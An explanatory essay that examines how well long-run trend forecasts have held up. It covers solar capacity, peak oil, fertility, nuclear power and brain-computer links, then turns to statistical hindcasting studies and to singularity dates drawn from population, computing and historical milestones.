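People who expect a trend to continue cite solar power, and people who expect it to level off cite aircraft speed or processor clock speed. Each side can find as many examples as it needs, so a list of famous misses cannot show whether forecasters more often overestimate or underestimate progress. The cases show why forecasters went wrong, but tests of forecasts across many technologies better show how large the errors usually are.

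### Solar power

Energy Bulletin recounts that in 2000 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2020. The world passed that level around 2009 and had more than 700 GW in 2020, about 40 times the forecast.

Later editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeated the error. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the projections with what happened. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, but assumed that annual additions would stay at about that level. Constant additions make total capacity rise in a straight line, while the real total was growing exponentially. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the main scenario of the 2018 edition even projected that additions would fall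 to 90 GW a year by 2035. The world added 664 GW in 2025.

pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reports that the agency's defenders say the *Outlook* contains scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario built on existing policies can miss because governments later adopt new ones. That would excuse the main scenario but not the others, and a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022 found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The same study found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the agency had trouble with fast-growing technologies in particular.

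In October 2025 the IEA expected nearly 600 GW of solar additions that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Counts of actual additions range from 647 to 690 GW, so the forecast was roughly 10% too low even though it was made with only three months of the year left.

Growth in annual solar additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The industry association SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall by 8% to 612 GW in 2026, the first fall in over 20 years, according to its *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). In China, new installations in the first nine months of 2026 were 55% lower than a year earlier, because the government had replaced fixed prices for solar electricity with competitive auctions.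 The 55% figure comes from the IEA's November report, which Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) summarises.

Solar deployment had stopped growing at a steady rate by May 2026, when Scott Alexander wrote that it grows at the same rate every year. In December 2025, the research company BloombergNEF had forecast the 2026 fall in annual additions, citing policy changes and saturated markets (Energy Connects, *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*, 2025). The earlier projections of flat additions lacked specific causes like these.

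One bad year is not enough to show where solar capacity will level off. If additions peaked in 2025, total capacity passed its inflection point at about 3,000 GW, and on a logistic curve the ceiling would be about 6,000 GW. But *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects another 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031. Additions would average 600 GW a year and take the total past 6,500 GW, above that ceiling. The IEA has wrongly projected roughly flat additions before, but this time it may be right.

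### Peak oil

M. King Hubbert, an American geologist at Shell, assumed that a region's yearly oil production follows a bell-shaped curve. The total extracted so far then follows an S-curve, and yearly production peaks at the S-curve's inflection point. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), Hubbert based the S-curve's ceiling on geologists' estimates of total recoverable oil. He calculated that United States production would peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, or around 1970 if it was 200 billion.

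American oil production peaked in 1970 and had roughly halved by 2008, which made Hubbert famous. The forecast that got the date right used the higher of his two estimates of total recoverable oil, which he considered less likely, and actual production in 1970 was about 17% above that forecast's curve. Still, he had dated the peak 14 years ahead, using information from outside the production data.

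Production then rose again as companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid. Geologists in 1956 had not counted this oil. The United States passed its 1970 record in 2018 and produced about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. A logistic curve with Hubbert's higher ceiling of 200 billion barrels and a 1970 peak of 3 billion barrels a year gives 1.2 million barrels a day for 2024. The country's total extraction has also now passed that ceiling. The amount of oil that companies can recover depends on its price and on their methods, so Hubbert's ceiling was never a fixed physical limit.

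Hubbert assumed a ceiling of 1,250 billion barrels on total world oil production and expected a peak around 2000 at about 34 million barrels a day. Actual production in 2000 was about twice that and still rising. The geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in 1998 that conventional oil would peak before 2010, and another geologist, Kenneth Deffeyes, placed the world peak in late 2005. World crude production then rose from about 74 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 83 million in 2018, and the United States accounted for more than half of the increase.

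Campbell and Laherrère had forecast the peak of conventional crude, which excludes shale oil. Their date was about right, since the IEA later put that peak at 2008, but it misled anyone who took it as the date when the world's total oil supply would begin to shrink.

### Birth rates

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, charts successive United Nations population projections for countries with falling birth rates. Each new projection showed the decline slowing from about the year it was published, but the rates kept falling steadily.

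The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The UN's 2022 revision projected a rate of about 0.9 for South Korea in 2023, and the actual rate was 0.72. For Chile, it projected about 1.5, and the actual rate was 1.2. These are large errors for forecasts one year ahead. They occurred partly because UN demographers expect very low fertility to recover somewhat, as it did in several European countries in the 1990s and 2000s. That expectation was reasonable given the available history, but it was based on a small group of countries.

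Fertility has to stop falling somewhere above zero, so the UN was bound to be right eventually in predicting that the decline would end. South Korea's fertility rate rose slightly to 0.75 in 2024, and Alexander acknowledges that the decline there may have flattened out.

### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s the world's nuclear capacity was doubling every two or three years. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast about 3,600 to 5,000 GW by 2000. American officials expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States. In 2000 the world had about 350 GW, a tenth of the forecast or less, and the United States had 104 reactors.

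The forecasters had assumed that growth would slow considerably from its recent rate, and they were still wrong by a factor of ten. World capacity was roughly 60 GW in 1974, so reaching 3,600 GW in 26 years required it to double only every 4.4 years.

Fewer nuclear reactors were built than forecast, partly because growth in electricity demand slowed. U.S. demand had doubled about every ten years before the 1973 oil crisis but grew much more slowly afterwards. Utilities that had ordered reactors for the expected demand cancelled more than 100 of them. Nuclear power also became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that the cost of American nuclear electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three over the decades they chart, and that experts' cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

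Annual construction starts on nuclear reactors peaked in 1976, but installed capacity kept rising fast until the mid-1980s because builders were still finishing earlier orders. A forecaster who fitted a curve to installed capacity would have learned of the slowdown nearly a decade later than one who counted construction starts.

### Links between brains and computers

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked an extrapolation about brain-computer links. People could send 2 bits a minute through such a link in 2002, and 40 bits a minute four years later. The argument was that if progress continued at this rate, the links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann called this a typical example of the reasoning behind the singularity.

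The original, more cautious claim was that a speed similar to natural speech "might be achieved by 2020" if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann (2007) quotes it in *If and Then* from the unpublished draft minutes of a 2006 workshop.

The arithmetic is also odd. Going from 2 bits a minute to 40 in four years means doubling every 11 months. Nordmann equates 40 bits with five letters, so the later rate is about one word a minute, while people speak at about 150. Closing that gap takes 7.2 doublings, so at the measured pace the rate would reach the speed of speech around 2013. Linear growth through the same two points would give only about four words a minute in 2020. But if the rate doubled every two years, the pace usually quoted for Moore's law, it would reach the speed of speech in about 2020. This fits Nordmann's suspicion that the meeting minutes implicitly relied on Moore's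 law.

He had good reason to object. Moore's law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. Nobody was coordinating research on brain-computer links in this way, and two measurements were weak evidence of any trend.

By 2020 the fastest published systems for free spelling reached about 12 words a minute. In 2021 a team at Stanford reported 18 words a minute from a paralysed man who imagined writing by hand. In 2023 two teams decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. The speed had risen nearly 80-fold in 17 years, doubling about every 2.7 years, but the workshop's date was too early.

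Nordmann had argued that the critical limit was the great concentration users needed to send each bit, and that removing it would require knowing far more about how thoughts relate to physical processes in the brain. The newer systems get around this limit by picking up the signals for moving a hand or the vocal tract, so a user only has to try to write or speak. As Nordmann had warned, none of them reads thoughts, but communication did not require it.

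### The misses together

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World solar capacity (IEA) | 2000 | 18 GW by 2020 | Over 700 GW | Expected little further growth in annual additions |
| Annual solar additions (IEA) | 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 664 GW in 2025 | The same |
| US oil production (Hubbert) | 1956 | Peak by about 1970, then lasting decline | Peak in 1970, new records from 2018 | Ceiling left out shale oil |
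| World oil production (Hubbert) | 1956 | Peak of 34 million barrels a day around 2000 | About 68 million in 2000, still rising | Ceiling too low |
| South Korean fertility rate (UN) | 2022 | About 0.9 in 2023 | 0.72 | Expected the decline to level off |
| World nuclear capacity (International Atomic Energy Agency) | 1974 | 3,600–5,000 GW in 2000 | About 350 GW | Demand slowed and costs rose |
| Brain-computer links (workshop minutes) | 2006 | Speed of speech by 2020 | About 12 words a minute | Two measurements, extended at an assumed rate |

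The nuclear and brain-computer forecasts overshot. The others, apart from Hubbert's date for the American peak, predicted that a trend would bend earlier than it did. Alexander collected several of these cases because they err in that direction.

### Tests on many technologies

A better test applies the same method to many technologies and counts every forecast. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

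Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. If x is the total number of units produced so far, Wright's law is

cost = A × x^(−w)

where A and w are constants, so each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

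Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production often grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law, in which cost is proportional to x^(−w), gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. The two disagree only when the growth rate of production changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster therefore gains little by switching between them, and large misses mostly reflect changes in how fast the technology itself improves.

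Farmer and Lafond asked how fast the errors grow with the length of the forecast. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the constant from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a shock, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

leaving aside a correction for having to estimate K. The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from misjudging the average rate. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that point, the misjudged rate is the larger source of error, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the span.

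They tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The model fitted the errors well once they allowed for similar shocks in neighbouring years, which makes the expected errors somewhat larger than the simple formula gives.

Farmer and Lafond also found that costs that fall faster fluctuate more. On average, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of the cost. With this relation, the formula can also give the typical error, in years, in a forecast of when the cost will reach a given level. The next table assumes a record of 20 yearly changes.

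| Yearly fall in cost | Error in cost after 20 years | Error in date after 10 years | Error in date after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | factor of 12.5 | 3.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 10% | factor of 1.8 | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 4% | factor of 1.4 | 4.9 years | 8.0 years |

A forecast for a fast-improving technology can be wrong by a factor of twelve about its cost but by only five years about when it will reach a given cost. When forecasts are based on five yearly changes instead of 20, the errors in dates predicted 20 years ahead grow to between 8 and 13 years. If a technology keeps improving and the milestone is a cost, simple trends usually predict the date to within a decade or so.

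### What the tests leave out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record. A forecaster in 1974 could not have known that nuclear power would be among them, so the test leaves out one of the worst overshoots on record. It also leaves out technologies that failed before anyone had collected a series of prices. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various parts of the data made little difference to the basic results, but they could not test the effect of technologies that were never in their data.

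The sample is also narrow. They class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium, and the rest include milk and beer. The steady costs of polystyrene or ammonia are weak evidence of how predictable an unfamiliar technology would be.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined technologies at a much earlier stage, which *MIT Technology Review* had predicted would be breakthroughs. It judged the forecasts poor and suggests that forecasters would do better to watch technologies that are already improving rapidly, as integrated circuits did for decades. That would help them find the next successful product, but it would restrict forecasts to things that already exist.

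In the broad test, neither overshoots nor undershoots clearly dominate. Farmer and Lafond's formula, which treats them as equally likely, describes the pooled errors well. For energy technologies in recent decades, however, undershoots have been much more common. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would have left the cost at 77% of its starting level, while the actual rate left it at 20%.

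Those projections came from large models of energy and the economy. Simple trends do better, but they have also underestimated progress. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert judgements and forecasts from formulas such as Wright's law with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The formulas were more accurate overall, but both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case. In Farmer and Lafond's own example, solar modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. That trend implies a price of about 26 cents in 2024, but by then manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents.

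These results are evidence against assuming that extrapolated trends are usually too optimistic. They do not show that forecasts are generally too cautious, because renewable energy received strong government support in these years and researchers chose to study it partly because it had done so well.

### From a cost to a milestone

Even a forecaster who predicts costs well needs to know how low the cost must fall before the predicted event happens. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 10% a year, and households will switch to it at a level the forecaster knows only to within a factor of four. The cost will take 13 years to fall from the top of that range to the bottom. On the figures above, a 20-year cost forecast would typically be off by about six years, so the larger uncertainty is about how households will respond to a given price.

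Solar installations fell in 2026 even though panels were very cheap, so low prices may not be enough to keep solar growing. Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026) reports that Francesco La Camera, the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency, blamed mainly the lack of grid capacity to carry the electricity. In the first half of the year, China turned away enough clean electricity to power Mexico for a year. Forecasters could not have predicted from the price history of solar panels how fast governments would build power lines.

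Forecasts of scientific milestones have a similar problem. Nordmann's example is the "lab on a chip", a device that makes many measurements from one drop of blood. Some people took the rising number of measurements to mean that doctors would soon predict diseases years ahead. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more data than they could use, and that better prediction depended on advances in pathology and physiology. The number of measurements per drop could grow exponentially for decades without showing when those advances would come.

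Researchers can also improve cost forecasts by checking them against new costs every year, and after thousands of checks they know how large the errors usually are. They can't do this for a milestone such as human-level machine intelligence, which happens at most once and which people may not agree has happened. The small errors that Farmer and Lafond found therefore apply to the measured quantity in a singularity forecast, but not to the forecaster's choice of what level of that quantity marks the milestone.

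## Singularity dates taken from long-run history

Records of a single technology rarely go back more than a few decades. Forecasters who wanted a longer trend have used two thousand years of world population, a century of computing, and lists of turning points since the Big Bang. Several of the singularity dates they calculated have passed.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They had 24 estimates of world population spread over about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The curve they fitted was

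N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that later writers usually simplify the formula to N = C/(t* − t), a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the date t*.

*Time* magazine reported soon afterwards that von Foerster wanted to dramatise the danger of rapid population growth, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He did not expect infinitely many people, and the day he named was his 115th birthday. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that might work through heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

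The formula predicted population well for three decades. During the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, and population began to fall below its predictions only around 1993. The formula gives 5.1 billion people for 1990, when the actual population was 5.3 billion. It gives 7.0 billion for 2000, compared with an actual 6.2 billion, and 29 billion for 2020, compared with 7.9 billion.

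The slowdown had started long before 1993. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who places the peak growth rate in the early 1960s, within a few years of von Foerster's paper. By about 1975 population was growing more slowly than the formula required, but the total had built up a lead and stayed above the curve for almost two more decades. Anyone comparing only the totals would have noticed the failure very late. Similarly, installed nuclear power capacity kept rising for years after construction starts had peaked.

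Von Foerster and his colleagues explained hyperbolic growth by arguing that people, unlike other animals, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size, a relationship that produces hyperbolic growth. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press agency that von Foerster's model agrees extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to about 1950. The economist Javier Birchenall thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law.

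Running the formula backwards also shows that it holds only for a limited period. It implies that the world had a population of one nearly 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

### Why the date recedes

On a hyperbola, the current growth rate is enough to calculate the date. If N = C/(t* − t), the percentage growth rate r is

r = 1/(t* − t)

which rearranges to

t* = t + 1/r

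A growth rate of 2% a year puts the date 50 years ahead, and 1% puts it 100 years ahead. The next table applies the formula to approximate growth rates from United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Growth rate | Years to infinity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 67 | 2027 |
| 1963 | 2.3% | 43 | 2006 |
| 2000 | 1.3% | 77 | 2077 |
| 2025 | 0.85% | 118 | 2143 |

The date moved two decades closer in three years, partly because famine in China had held growth down around 1960. It then receded by 137 years between 1963 and 2025.

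How fast t* recedes depends on the kind of growth. If population followed the hyperbola, t* would stay fixed. Under exponential growth, r is constant, so t* recedes by one year each year and always remains equally far off. If the world adds the same number of people every year, r falls as the total rises, and t* recedes by two years each year. Since 1963, it has receded by an average of 2.2 years per year. A forecaster can therefore test a hyperbolic forecast by recalculating t* every few years, and if it keeps receding, growth is not hyperbolic.

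### How Kurzweil reached 2045

Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) traces Ray Kurzweil's date, which does not depend on a formula becoming infinite, to a short calculation in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil put the computing power of one human brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, so ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶. His milestone was the year when that year's new computers would together be a billion times more powerful than all human brains, performing 10³⁵ operations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations per second by the mid-2040s, so reaching the milestone would cost about a trillion dollars a year.

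Kurzweil did not explain why he chose a billion rather than a million or a trillion. The choice makes little difference on his schedule. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, so computing per dollar would have to double 33 times in the next 22 years, or once every eight months. A milestone a thousand times lower would arrive only about seven years earlier.

An independent estimate once supported this schedule. In 2011, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López calculated that the world's capacity to process information on machines had grown 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. The doubling time had fallen from 16 months to 12. Letters from Prometheus finds that extending this acceleration leads to about 10³⁵ operations per second by the mid-2040s, but calls it unreasonable to project a trend from 1986–2007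 so far ahead.

According to the same essay, the best computing per dollar in 2023 was about 100 times lower than Kurzweil had predicted, even by the data in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. A rough check on Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card gives a similar result. The card went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599 and performs about 83 trillion operations per second at standard precision. This works out to 5 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, about 200 times below the forecast. At the lower precision that AI systems often use, the card is about four times faster, which is still about 50 times below the forecast.

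If the shortfall is 100-fold, computing per dollar is 6.6 doublings behind Kurzweil's schedule. Making them up takes about 7 years at one doubling a year, or 17 years at one every two and a half years, roughly the pace of graphics chips between 2006 and 2021. If growth then returned to his schedule, his date for the singularity would move from 2045 to about 2052 or 2062.

But the shortfall matters much more as evidence that growth is slower than Kurzweil expected. From 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2023, computing per dollar must double 40 times to reach 10²⁶. That would take until 2063 at one doubling a year, or until about 2123 at one every two and a half years. Higher spending could not make up much of the difference, since making up even the hundredfold shortfall of 2023 would raise spending from $1 trillion a year to $100 trillion, nearly the whole output of the world economy.

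Kurzweil still gives 2045 as the date. Letters from Prometheus notes that his 2024 book still emphasises the exponential growth of computing per dollar but no longer predicts figures for it. He now expects that by then a link with millions of channels between the brain and computers will merge people with AI. This could happen even if $1,000 does not buy 10²⁶ operations per second, but in that case his old calculation would no longer support the date.

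Kurzweil's earlier predictions also tended to come true late. Members of the online forum LessWrong checked 172 claims he made in 1999 about 2009, and judged 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 claims about 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020.

### Modis's 28 milestones

Other forecasters date the singularity from the spacing of important events. Theodore Modis collected timelines of history's most important turning points from 15 sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He grouped their 302 events into 28 clusters, which he calls canonical milestones. The list begins with the Big Bang and includes the origin of life, the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. The 28th milestone, which he dates to 1995, is the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

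Modis acknowledges that the data are weak. Only 12 of the timelines were independent. Boyer had supplied no dates, so Modis added them himself, and another timeline consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

To turn the list into a trend, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 are equally important. The change from each milestone is therefore

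change = importance/years to the next milestone

so a shorter gap means more change. Modis plotted this quantity against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 27, and fitted two curves. Each fitted value gives the length of a gap and so the date of the following milestone. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, repeats the dates he had first calculated two decades earlier.

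| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The fitted curve is exponential only when plotted against the number of milestones, and it reaches infinity at a finite date when plotted against years. Change rises by a factor of 2.1 at each milestone, so each gap is less than half as long as the one before, and infinitely many gaps fit into a finite time. Modis calculated that by 2022 a new milestone would arrive every six days, and that the amount of change would become infinite less than a year later.

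Both curves fit the past about equally well. Modis notes that the change per milestone departs from a plain exponential only after the 23rd milestone, so the choice between the two forecasts depends on the last five gaps, which are 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. The first four shrink by a factor of at least 2.4 each time, and only the last breaks the pattern. If Modis had counted the microprocessor of 1971 as a milestone, the gap after 1950 would have been 21 years and the pattern would have continued.

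The logistic curve reaches 50.1% of its ceiling, almost exactly its midpoint, at the 28th milestone. Modis concludes that change is now at its maximum and will soon decline. But logistic curves fitted too early tend to have their midpoint near the end of the data, so this fit is weak evidence of a real peak.

Modis also offers a physical argument for expecting the world's complexity to rise and then fall, as it does when cream is stirred into coffee. The mixture is simple to describe at the start, complicated halfway through and simple again once blended. The comparison gives a reason to expect an eventual decline, but it cannot date the peak. It also applies to closed systems, and Modis accepts that the world his milestones describe is open.

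### Whether any of the five milestones occurred

Modis argues that the exponential forecast has already failed, because it predicted five milestones by 2021 and none occurred. He grants that there have been many smaller advances since the mid-1990s but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

Recent progress in AI makes this disputable. In his 2012 chapter, Modis observed that people had recognised the importance of the internet while it was still spreading. Language models qualify as important by that standard, since hundreds of millions of people began using them within a few years. AI systems now also help researchers build better ones.

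If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 counts as the next milestone, the gap after 1995 is about 27 years, much shorter than the previous gap of 45 years. Change would then still be accelerating, contrary to Modis's claim that it has peaked. The exponential forecast would still be wrong, because its first date would be 13 years too early and its other four milestones would be missing.

Modis could reply that AI belongs to a later milestone, since he suggests that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, could count as the milestone of 2033. But if AI can count towards 2033 however much it has changed by 2026, the logistic forecast is hard to test. Modis gives no rule for deciding whether a cluster of events is important enough to be a milestone or which year to assign it.

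The method also doesn't identify what the next milestones would be. Boyer's timeline includes humans devastating the environment and then disappearing, but gives no dates for these future events. Modis thinks some scientists might find them more plausible for 2033 and 2078 than a singularity, though he suggests teleportation or the creation of life for 2078.

### Hyperbolas that end in the 2020s

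Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, discuss fits that use calendar time directly. For Modis's list, the rate at which milestones arrive is

2.054/(2029 − t)

milestones per year. For a similar list of 20 events by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, the rate is 1.886/(2027 − t). These formulas become infinite in 2029 and 2027.

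The fit to Modis's list is already hard to reconcile with recent history. The gap after a milestone is the inverse of the rate, so a milestone in 1995 implies another 16.6 years later. Repeating the calculation gives milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. AI could count as one of these, but it would be difficult to find three more of the same importance.

Bellina and colleagues explain the hyperbolas with a theory in which innovations come from combining existing ones. If any combination of past innovations can produce a new one, each addition multiplies the number of possible combinations, so innovations arrive faster and faster. For population they count only pairs of people, which gives growth proportional to N².

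When they fitted their models to the data themselves, they got very different dates.

| Record | Earlier date | Date from the new fit |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones | 2029 | 2058, give or take 18 years |
| Panov's events | 2027 | 2016, give or take 3 years |
| World population | 2026 | 2084 |
| World economic output | 2005 (output per person) | 2048 |

Part of the difference for Modis's list comes from different reference years. Modis gives his dates in years before 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the internet and the genome in 2015 instead of 1995. Correcting this moves their singularity date from 2058 to 2038.

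The new date for population is also doubtful because their fitted curve overstates current growth. It implies that the world gains about 120 million people a year, which they describe as in line with the actual increase in 2020–2023. That increase averaged 75 million, so the curve's figure is 60% too high. A curve fitted to a thousand years of data can match the overall rise well and still be wrong about the present growth rate, which matters most for the date.

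Bellina and colleagues warn against trusting any of these dates. Their models leave out outside limits, such as scarce resources, so the date when the formula becomes infinite cannot show when growth will slow. They add that the infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. People and inventions arrive one at a time, and a model that advances in steps of fixed length has a finite value at every date.

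They also warn that the date depends heavily on when the data end, and give an example they attribute to the 1960 paper. Using data up to the year 800, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have predicted one only 30 years ahead. Napoleon's figure cannot be right as stated, because a date 30 years ahead requires population growth of 3.3% a year, and the world was growing by roughly half a percent around 1800. That rate puts t* at about 2000, within 30 years of von Foerster's date of 2026. The figures therefore make more sense as errors in predicting that date. On that reading, a hyperbola fitted in 1800 would have been stable for a long time, and it failed only because population growth later changed.

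### Do people remember too many recent events?

Lists of milestones may also show acceleration because people remember recent events better. Modis raises this possibility himself. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether anyone would know what either was in a thousand years, and conceded that fading memory alone could explain the whole exponential pattern.

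A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose important events occur at a constant rate, but the chance that an event makes the list is inversely proportional to its age. The list then contains as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and as many again from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. Events therefore seem to speed up towards the date the list was made, whatever that date is.

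Modis's list has nearly this shape. If one starts five years before 2000 and goes back in tenfold steps, the first step contains one milestone and the other nine contain two to four each. Real acceleration towards a singularity around 2000 would produce the same pattern, so one cannot tell from the list alone which explanation is right. Combining many timelines reduces the influence of any one author's preferences but does not remove a bias that all the authors share.

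In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly in 2005, Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart over the 30 years that Kurzweil had left out. By the end of the extended line, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Because both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one measures time before the present, a straight line means that the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the event's age. The gap therefore shrinks to zero as the age does, so the line reaches the singularity at the present, whatever year the chart is drawn.

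Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on such axes. For forecasts, he pointed instead to a chart of how long communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. His reply answers Drum but not the objection about memory, which also applies to the milestone chart's account of the past.

Measures that do not depend on anyone's choice of events give mixed evidence of acceleration. Estimates show that growth in world population and output sped up over many centuries, so the long-run acceleration is not just an illusion of memory. More recently, some of these measures have slowed. Productivity in the United States grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019, according to Letters from Prometheus. This slowdown is the opposite of what an approaching singularity should produce, but one country over 70 years is a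 narrow sample.

### Which growth equations reach infinity

A record of accelerating growth does not by itself imply that a singularity has a date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out which equations become infinite at a finite time. His subject is AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any quantity A whose growth depends on its own level:

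A′ = f(A)

Since A rises at speed f(A), climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total wait:

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If growth never stops and this sum is finite, A becomes infinite at a definite date. For f(A) = A², the sum is 1/A₀, so A becomes infinite sooner if it starts higher. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the sum has no limit, so A never becomes infinite.

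| Growth equation | Kind of growth | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A′ = √A | Like the square of time | No |
| A′ = A | Exponential | No |
| A′ = A ln A | Exponential of an exponential | No |
| A′ = A (ln A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A′ = A^1.001 | Hyperbolic, very steep | Yes |
| A′ = A² | Hyperbolic | Yes |
| A′ = e^A | Slow until just before the date, then explosive | Yes |

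The table assumes that improvements feed back instantly. In reality each round of feedback takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose A starts at 2 and increases by A² each year. Its values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. A is still finite after any number of years, whereas in the continuous version of the same equation it reaches infinity after six months.

Ord proves that stepwise growth produces a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the growing quantity, A, must eventually pass every level. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼ and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on fail it because their sum grows without limit, so even if A were multiplied by 2^A in each generation, it would not reach infinity at a finite date. If the times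 shrink slightly faster than this, A can reach infinity at a finite date even by growing in ever smaller amounts, provided that the sum of those amounts grows without limit.

This explains why the population formula had to fail before the date it predicted. On a hyperbola, population doubles whenever the time left until that date halves. With 18 months left, population would have had to double in nine months, which is the length of a pregnancy.

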